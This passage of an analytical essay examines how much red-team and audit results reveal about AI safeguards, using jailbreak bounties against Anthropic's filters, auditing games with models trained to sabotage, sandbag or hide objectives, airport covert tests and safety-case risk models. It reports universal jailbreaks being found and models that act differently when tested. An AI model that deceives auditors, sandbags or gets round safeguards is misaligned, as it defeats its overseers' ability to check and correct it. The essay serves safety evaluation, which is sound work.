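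The result also depends on what counts as a new kind. Almost every kind appears only once if each wording of a jailbreak counts separately, and nothing is left to discover after the second success if all jailbreaks count as one kind. Li and colleagues suggest a practical definition: a failure is new if the repairs for earlier failures would not have prevented it. The insurer could apply this test to its own findings, but it would need far more of them than a six-week exercise produces. The estimate also ignores how severe each failure is. A fault that wastes a minute of a programmer's time counts the same as one that deletes the company's database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could be arbitrarily harmful.

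## What it shows when a red team finds nothing

Suppose the insurer hires a different red team next year, and after six weeks the testers report that they couldn't reach the claims database. Their failure can make it less likely that a way in exists, but it can't rule one out. How much less likely depends on the team's detection power, which is the probability that it would find a weakness of a given kind if there were one. How much a failed attack shows matters most to people who want testers to be stronger than any real attacker, because their argument depends on the testers failing.

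### How far an empty report should change a defender's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before the exercise, that the weakness exists, and let d be the detection power. If the team never reports a weakness that isn't there, the probability that the weakness exists after an empty report is:

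p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that 80 out of 100 companies like the insurer have a certain weakness, and that a red team with 60% detection power tests them all. It finds the weakness at 48 companies, misses it at 32, and finds nothing at the 20 that don't have it. So 52 companies receive an empty report, and 32 of them, or 62%, have the weakness. A team with 95% power would miss it at only four companies, so 4 of the 24 companies with empty reports, or 17%, would have it.

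| Probability before the exercise (invented) | After an empty report, 60% power | After an empty report, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 62% | 17% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% |

The bottom row may be the realistic one for a claim as broad as "there is some way in", since Sandia's red team found weaknesses in every system it assessed. Someone who starts out 99% sure that a way in exists should still think it very likely after an excellent team fails to find one.

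A red team's chance of finding a weakness also depends on the kind of weakness. The same testers might find 95% of old passwords left in memory but only 5% of the software flaws that nobody else has discovered. If they found nothing, their report would be good evidence that no old passwords were left in memory, but almost no evidence that the software was free of undiscovered flaws.

Hiring more teams helps only if they miss different things. If three teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding a weakness, at least one of them will find it 94% of the time. But the 60% may mean that any competent team finds the same easier 60% of weaknesses and overlooks the rest. In that case the insurer could pay for three exercises and learn no more than from one.

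### Two attempts to break Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of red teams that found nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that check users' messages to an AI model and the model's answers, and block dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions about such weapons. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

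The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The participants also found a fault Anthropic wasn't looking for. A mistake in the set-up let them read a little more of an answer after the filter had flagged it.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did so on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

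Several things had changed between the two rounds. Bounty participants could usually resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, whereas an automatic grader gave challenge participants their results immediately. The filters had probably changed too. Anthropic had built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic than the unguarded model did. Sharma and colleagues tested it on chemical weapons, the subject of the challenge, but the announcement doesn't specify which version the public attacked. Anthropic notes that the grader made the challenge easier than real misuse, because a criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate persistent attackers and fix the weaknesses they exploited.

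Luck may explain part of the difference. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour test will find none about 28% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation if all four people who got through every question are counted. At four per 3,700 hours, there was less than a 1% chance that no one in the bounty would do so, yet none of its participants got more than six of the ten answers in full detail. These figures treat every hour as equal, which gives casual participants too much credit, but they suggest that the changes in conditions also affected the results.

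Later tests cast doubt on the bounty's result. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated filters on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teamers testing filters on that model found four methods that answered every target question with half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours each. Anthropic then built a system that was cheaper to run and checked suspicious conversations twice. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools, so the programme had missed an existing weakness.

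Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's final system over about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. This test was much smaller than the test of an older system, which found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. If the final system were exactly as weak as the older one, 198,000 attempts would still turn up none about 32% of the time. The testers also found only one lesser vulnerability, when they would have been expected to find between three and four at the older system's rate. Both results suggest an improvement, but neither is strong evidence on its own.

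Whether a red team reports nothing also depends on what counts as a finding. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that Anthropic was still reporting no universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model. The company had classified a jailbreak that provoked a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The distinction matters to a developer worried about novices who need help at every step of making a weapon, but a narrow jailbreak is enough for someone who needs only one answer.

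### Measuring detection power with planted faults

Anthropic learned that its bounty could miss things because other people happened to find what it had missed. Instead of waiting for that, defenders can plant faults themselves and count how many the testers find. Before the next exercise, the few managers at the insurer who know about it could add ten weaknesses, such as an old administrator password in a shared folder. They would need to remove the weaknesses afterwards and watch them closely until then, since a criminal could find them too.

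If the testers find six of the ten planted faults, the best estimate of their detection power is 60%, but with only ten faults the true power could easily be anywhere from 26% to 88%. With the invented starting probability of 80%, the chance that a comparable natural weakness remains after an otherwise empty report would be between 33% and 75%. To show with 95% confidence that its power is at least 95%, a team would have to find 59 planted faults without missing any.

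*CleanScore* (2026) applies the method to searches for signs that an AI model has already seen a benchmark's questions. After ten searches without a clear result, the researchers trained a model on some of the questions and repeated the search to learn how much it missed. They left another 100 questions out of the training for comparison. They also calculated how large a search they would need to rule out more, and designed one with 800 questions.

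### Blind audits of AI models

In AI research, the planted fault is often a habit that researchers train into a model and auditors must find without being told what it is. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in its scoring and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The game showed that auditors can find such an objective, but it gave only a rough idea of how often they would, because three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% and all four teams were looking for the same fault. The same year, an automated auditor built by Anthropic found seven of ten planted behaviours.

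In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then tested the company's pre-release model audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent put all five through about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor, given two hours to study the results, classified every model correctly. The agent's own summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging thousands of conversations hid that behaviour.

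Three successes out of three are compatible with detection power as low as 37%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, as the report's title indicates. Nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing, and one mentioned its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues say that models that made only plausible-looking mistakes would be much harder to catch.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. It trained five models, some to sandbag and others to serve as decoys. To make the auditors' task harder, it gave both kinds distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors tried ten detection methods, with mixed success.

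*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could find flaws planted in research projects. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions, with 33 planted flaws in total. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits of 90 minutes each. They could see the whole record of a project, use AI assistants and run their own experiments. In 155 chances to identify a flaw, they fully identified it 17% of the time and partly identified it another 9%. For 16 of the 33 flaws, none of them found even part of the flaw. An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments.

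The auditors also tended to miss the same flaws, so adding auditors helped less than a simple calculation would predict. If each flaw had the same 17% chance of discovery in every audit, all the audits together would have fully identified about 58% of the flaws, but they identified only 42%.

This study also shows why detection power is not enough when auditors raise false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues told the auditors that each project had an even chance of being sabotaged, and asked how suspicious they were of each one. With the alarm threshold at 54% suspicion, the auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. A project that they did not flag still had a 42% chance of being sabotaged. A threshold of 30% caught 82% of sabotaged projects but also flagged 73% of honest ones, so a project that was not flagged still had a 40% chance of being sabotaged.

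An alarm is even weaker evidence of sabotage when sabotage is rare. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects that the auditors judged more likely than not to be sabotaged would actually be sabotaged.

### Covert tests at US airports

Airport screening is another search that usually finds nothing, and the US government measures how well it detects threats by sending people through checkpoints with fake weapons. In 2015, testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general posed as passengers and got mock explosives or banned weapons past the screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported the result for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, and government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

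The inspector general's staff tested 20 airports again in 2017. A source told ABC News that the failure rate was about 80%, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The government keeps the detailed results secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the screeners had improved or the testers had used easier tests.

The 2015 result shows that a checkpoint was a weak barrier to anyone who prepared as the testers did. When a screener lets a bag through, that is almost no evidence that the bag is free of weapons hidden the way the testers hid theirs. But a failure rate of 96% does not mean that 96% of attacks would succeed. A real attacker has to obtain a working bomb and get it to the airport unnoticed, and a tester with a mock device skips both steps. Testers who set out to beat the system may also hide things in ways that would not occur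 to most criminals. The tests also cannot count the people who never try because they expect a search.

Even this narrower conclusion depends on which tests the government runs. GAO's *Aviation Security*, published in 2019, urged the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, to base more of its own covert tests on risk. Officials in one of the two TSA offices that run such tests chose scenarios largely by their own judgement, according to Transportation Today's *GAO recommends nine actions to improve TSA security, screening*. A failure rate from such tests applies only to the scenarios chosen, and it may change only because the scenarios did.

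The same office had trouble keeping its tests secret. GAO found that a test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned the screeners. A warning would make screening look better than it was, and a very cunning tester could make it look worse. A House bill of the same year, sponsored by Elijah Cummings, called for covert tests that yield statistically valid results, according to PolicyRisk's *Covert Testing and Risk Mitigation Improvement Act of 2019* (2019).

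The TSA was also slow to act on what it learned. Defense Daily, citing GAO's findings, reported that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities for repair since 2015, and that by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them through the process it had created for this. According to GAO, officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start on a repair. The inspector general's office reported in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) that the TSA had agreed with all eight recommendations from the 2017 tests but had completed only one. An organisation in that position needs to fix the failures it already knows about more than it needs a precise failure rate.

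### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A team that finds 60% of planted faults has shown its detection rate only for planted faults. Natural faults may be easier or harder to find, and critics of the method can give reasons for either.

Researchers who train a habit into a model tend to change the model in a narrow, recognisable way. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones that picked up a bad habit gradually. Auditors also search harder when they know somebody has hidden something, and in real work they rarely expect a 50% chance of sabotage.

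On the other hand, someone who plants a fault can hide it carefully, which nobody does with an ordinary mistake such as a forgotten password. The saboteur in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had already seen the honest results and so knew which conclusion to overturn. No human or AI auditor identified any of the flaws in the attacks that the saboteur rated hardest to catch. This makes the test harsher than a search for ordinary mistakes, but perhaps fairer as a test of defences against a deliberate enemy, who would also choose the attacks least likely to be found.

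Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which they planted 14 behaviours by different methods. An AI investigator searched each model repeatedly with various tools. On average, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had received stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same behaviours. If a defender initially thought there was an 80% chance that a model had a planted behaviour, an unsuccessful search would lower that to 66% at the higher detection rate and 76% at the lower one.

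Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless planting can distort the result in either direction. Some training methods left traces inside a model that revealed the planted behaviour. Others damaged the model's general abilities, which could make the behaviour harder to find. For example, a model trained to answer only yes or no gave auditors no explanation to examine. Across 19 models, one tool for reading a model's internal calculations worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an altered model has kept its knowledge and conversational ability, and otherwise resembles the original. These checks would remove the clumsiest planted faults, but a model can pass them all and still differ from one whose fault arose without planting.

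Sheshadri and colleagues more modestly suggest planting faults in many ways and distrusting any tool that works on only one kind. This gives a range of detection powers, and a cautious defender can use the lowest. The insurer could also put back weaknesses that earlier testers or criminals exploited, such as the technician's password. These faults are natural, but somebody has already found them, so they probably make the testers look somewhat better than they are.

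Natural faults that an audit missed are a useful check on all of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model and noted some mild misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. METR suspected there was more, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The insurer could keep a similar record of every weakness found after a red team has left, and note whether the testers had a fair chance of finding it. Collecting enough cases to estimate how often red teams find weaknesses would take years, and the estimate would still be too high because the record would omit weaknesses that nobody ever notices.

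## Whether red-team results can be turned into an estimate of risk

Knowing exactly how good its red team is would not be enough for a developer to estimate how much harm to expect from releasing a model. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and how much its answers would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine all these factors into one estimate.

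The estimate supports a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting. In the example, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give real help to someone planning a large-scale attack. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a limit, because it can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous.

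Clymer and colleagues' proposal adds a risk calculation to the five-step plan in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2025. Under the plan, a developer states which harm and which attackers it is worried about, describes its safeguards, collects evidence of how well they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all this is enough.

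### From hours of effort to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask to cause one kind of harm, such as making a pathogen. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer them. They may reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same assistant would give without safeguards.

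The developer draws a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had gotten the model to answer after each hour of work. Suppose a tester spends 30 hours getting answers to three of 50 requests, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets the other 47 within an hour. The attack success rate would be 100%. The curve also shows the 30 hours of slow progress, during which a real attacker might have given up.

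Account bans need separate treatment. In normal service the developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests, but banned testers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds hours to their total. A second red team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. Similarly, OpenAI has switched off some of its enforcement during AISI's tests so that the institute could probe parts of the system separately.

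The developer combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The next stage, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts that time into harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people expected to attempt an attack each year, and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for a world where anyone can use it without safeguards. The red team's results then provide a version for the assistant with its safeguards:

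p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day. If Q is five, the attacker has 100 answers after 20 days and might by then have a 4% chance of success. If getting those 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same 4% only after 60 days, and many would have quit by then. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant didn't exist, which leaves the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

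### A small example

Suppose that 50 people a year would try to carry out an attack with the assistant's help, and that each would have a 4% chance of success without safeguards. The developer should expect two successful attacks a year. If it estimates from its red team's results that the safeguards would deter all but 10 of these people, it should expect 0.4 successful attacks a year. But if the red team overstated the effort needed to get past the safeguards and 25 people persist, the expected number is 1.0.

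| | People who persist | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 | 2.0 | 87% |
| Safeguards, if the red team is right | 10 | 0.4 | 34% |
| Safeguards, if it overstated the effort | 25 | 1.0 | 64% |

A developer with a limit of 0.5 would release the assistant based on the red team's figures, but the risk would be twice the limit if those figures were wrong. An error of that size would only require the red team to be 2.3 times slower than the attackers. If half of the remaining attackers give up after every 70 hours of fruitless work, 10 of the 50 would keep going long enough to beat safeguards that take 163 hours, and 25 would do so if the safeguards take 70. Anthropic's bounty programme missed a universal jailbreak that outside experts then found, which shows that even a serious test can overstate how hard safeguards are to beat.

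These figures also assume that people who give up on the assistant abandon the attack. If they carried on without it, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the 50 people would cause 0.25 expected attacks even if the assistant did not exist. Persisting with the assistant raises a person's chance by 3.5 percentage points, so the uplift is 0.35 expected attacks if 10 people persist and about 0.9 if 25 do.

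### Testing again after release

The estimate can quickly go out of date. If one user finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the other attackers need only the few minutes it takes to find the post, instead of 163 hours. All 50 might then persist, and the expected number of attacks would return to two.

Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working for as long as the assistant is available. The testers would search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would, and have a budget to buy them. Whenever the results suggested that the risk would exceed the limit, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

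Clymer and colleagues admit that they chose a month arbitrarily, but they defend it as fast enough with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because a novice needs a long time to complete an attack even with full help from the AI. This reasoning doesn't work for attacks that take only a few days or need only a few answers, which they leave as an open problem.

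### Assumptions that carry the weight

The estimate rests mainly on four assumptions:

- The safeguards in the test are a fair stand-in for those in service.
- The testers are more able than novice attackers.
- The requests are representative of what attackers would ask.
- The experts are right about how long attackers would persist.

The safeguards are the easiest part for a developer to check, by rerunning the successful attacks on the released system, but even this can go wrong. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI did report that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers.

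To check the testers' ability, a developer could give novices the same task, with harmless questions in place of the dangerous ones, and compare how many hours they and the red team need. Clymer and colleagues also recommend hiring people who have a record of beating safeguards and own no shares in the developer, and paying them bonuses for success. Able testers then stand in for weaker attackers, as in the dominance argument. But the safety case only requires testers to be better on average than individual novices, and one highly skilled user who shares a jailbreak can make all the novices as effective as that user. Continued testing catches the jailbreak if it appears somewhere the testers look, but not if it circulates privately.

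It is harder to establish whether the requests are representative. Two groups of experts could write separate lists, and if the lists differed greatly, at least one group must have missed something. The developer could also compare the lists with requests that its filters have flagged, although very few of those will come from people planning mass harm. Where there are many routes to harm, as with malware, no list is likely to cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, because testers who fail at those would probably fail at the others.

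Nobody has a good way to check how long attackers would persist. A developer can see how long users keep trying after a refusal, but most of them aren't planning an attack, and when a user stops, the developer can't tell whether they have given up or switched to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect attackers to switch. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost only $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

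A person deterred by one assistant may therefore still carry out an attack with another. If all 40 people who gave up in the example found an equally capable assistant with weak safeguards, the expected number of attacks would be 2.0 again. The first developer's safety case would still be sound, because its assistant would account for only 0.4 of those attacks, but the public would be no safer than before.

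### How much to trust the number

Experts also have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. Errors in these figures multiply. If a cautious developer doubles its best guess for the number of attackers, the share who persist, the chance of success and the damage, its risk estimate will be 16 times what its best guesses imply. Clymer and colleagues recommend caution but warn that too much of it amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens developers for no reason. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model.

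A risk estimate based on red-team results is more reliable for comparisons than for totals. If safeguards deter 40 out of 50 would-be attackers, they cut the expected number of successful attacks by 80%. The reduction would be the same if there were 500 attackers and the same share were deterred, or if each attacker had a 1% chance of success. A developer comparing two safeguards can therefore ignore some of the least certain guesses, but it needs all of them to show that the risk is below a fixed limit.

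The calculation also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Their safety case includes a separate claim that the assistant can't push the risk above the limit in any other way, such as by helping skilled attackers. That claim is supported only by the judgement of experts who have studied tests of what the assistant can do. Relying on their judgement alone may be reasonable for a model that can explain a laboratory technique to a beginner but is of little use to a professional. It is much harder to defend in computer security, where OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal organisations among the possible attackers. A state can pay people to look for jailbreaks all year, so it makes little sense to estimate how many hours it would try before giving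 up.

### How long jailbreaks take

UK AISI publishes a simpler version of the effort curve, which is the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the later one, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. OpenAI has since published AISI's results for two OpenAI models.

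| System | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two systems | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two systems | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyber | Often a matter of hours |

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its December report, and in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. The times taken to find them don't form a trend, because the tests differed in subject and in how much the testers could see. Protection also varies widely between companies and between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

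An extra seven hours would deter hardly any attackers as Clymer and colleagues define them, since they count only people prepared to work on an attack for more than two weeks. At the invented dropout rate used above, about three of the 50 would give up. But AISI's testers are experts, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. The testers also didn't lose accounts as they worked. In the GPT-5.6 tests, they could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, which an ordinary attacker could not. A developer would have to adjust for all of these differences before using the hours in an uplift model.

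The two sets of results for the GPT-5.6 family, both published in July 2026, show how large the adjustment could be. AISI's experts often needed only hours, while FAR.AI's automated attacks found no universal jailbreak and implied that one would cost more than $14,000. The results are compatible because AISI had inside information and people who could think of new methods, whereas FAR.AI's software recombined known ones. Neither directly measures what a novice would need. Even $14,000 is less than half the largest budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

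Hours of human effort may also become a poor measure. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, the attacker's main cost is computing, so the developer would do better to plot its curves against dollars spent instead of hours.

A successful jailbreak may not lead to harm. AISI cautions that an answer to a forbidden question may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. But jailbreaks don't necessarily make a model less capable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and blocking turned off, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

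### What OpenAI relied on when it released its models

OpenAI's published reasons for releasing its 2026 models follow the first half of this method but not the second. For GPT-5.6, the company accepted that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aimed to make them hard to find. It ran automated attacks for more than 700,000 hours of computing time. With blocking turned on, its best jailbreak completed 10% of the hacking tasks at first and none after further repairs. OpenAI also tried to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

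OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes something close to an effort curve. It reports how often the model withstands every attack when attackers are allowed a given number of attempts. It measures effort in attempts rather than hours, and the test leaves out the filters that protect the model in normal service.

The decision to release Astra was the most serious test of this approach so far, because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI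 concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not estimate how many attackers would persist or how much harm to expect.

A judgement of this kind avoids presenting guesses as measurements, but outsiders can't easily argue with it. If OpenAI had written that it expected 10 attackers to persist, a critic could have replied that 25 was more likely and shown what difference that made. Because OpenAI wrote "sufficiently" instead, a critic can't tell which evidence would have changed the decision.

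### What a test is worth

Economists who study security spending ask how much a test improves what the defender does next, which is a less demanding question than how large the risk is. They treat a penetration test as an option to buy information before deciding what to fix.

Suppose the insurer can afford to strengthen only one of its help desk and its file server this year. Attackers will use whichever is weaker, and the insurer thinks there is a 60% chance that this is the help desk. Fixing the weaker one would save it $500,000 in expected losses, and fixing the other would save nothing. Without a test, it should fix the help desk, for an expected saving of $300,000. A test that always identified the weaker one would raise this to $500,000, so it would be worth up to $200,000. A test that was right 80% of the time would be worth up to $100,000.

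If the insurer were already 95% sure about the help desk, even the perfect test would be worth only $25,000. It would be worth nothing if the insurer planned to fix the help desk whatever the testers reported.

The argument also applies to repeated tests. Economists can prove that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system is secure, if attackers always choose the weakest point and the defender doesn't know which point that is. In this model, testing almost always increases the benefit of each dollar spent on security. The insurer would have trouble following the advice because no test will show that its system is secure. It would have to stop when another test seemed likely to cost more than it would save.

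This approach still requires some estimate of risk, since the insurer had to put a figure on its losses. But the estimate only needs to be accurate enough to choose between two repairs. The insurer would make the same choice if its losses were half or twice as large, although the test would be worth half or twice as much.

An AI developer can use the same reasoning to decide how precise its safety case has to be. With a limit of five expected attacks a year, the developer in the example could release its assistant whether 10 people persisted or all 50 did, and a better red team would not change the decision. With a limit of 0.5, the decision depends on whether more or fewer than 12 persist. More red teaming is a good use of the developer's money if its uncertainty is mostly about how quickly attackers could find a jailbreak, but another thousand hours of testing would barely reduce uncertainty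 about how soon they would give up.
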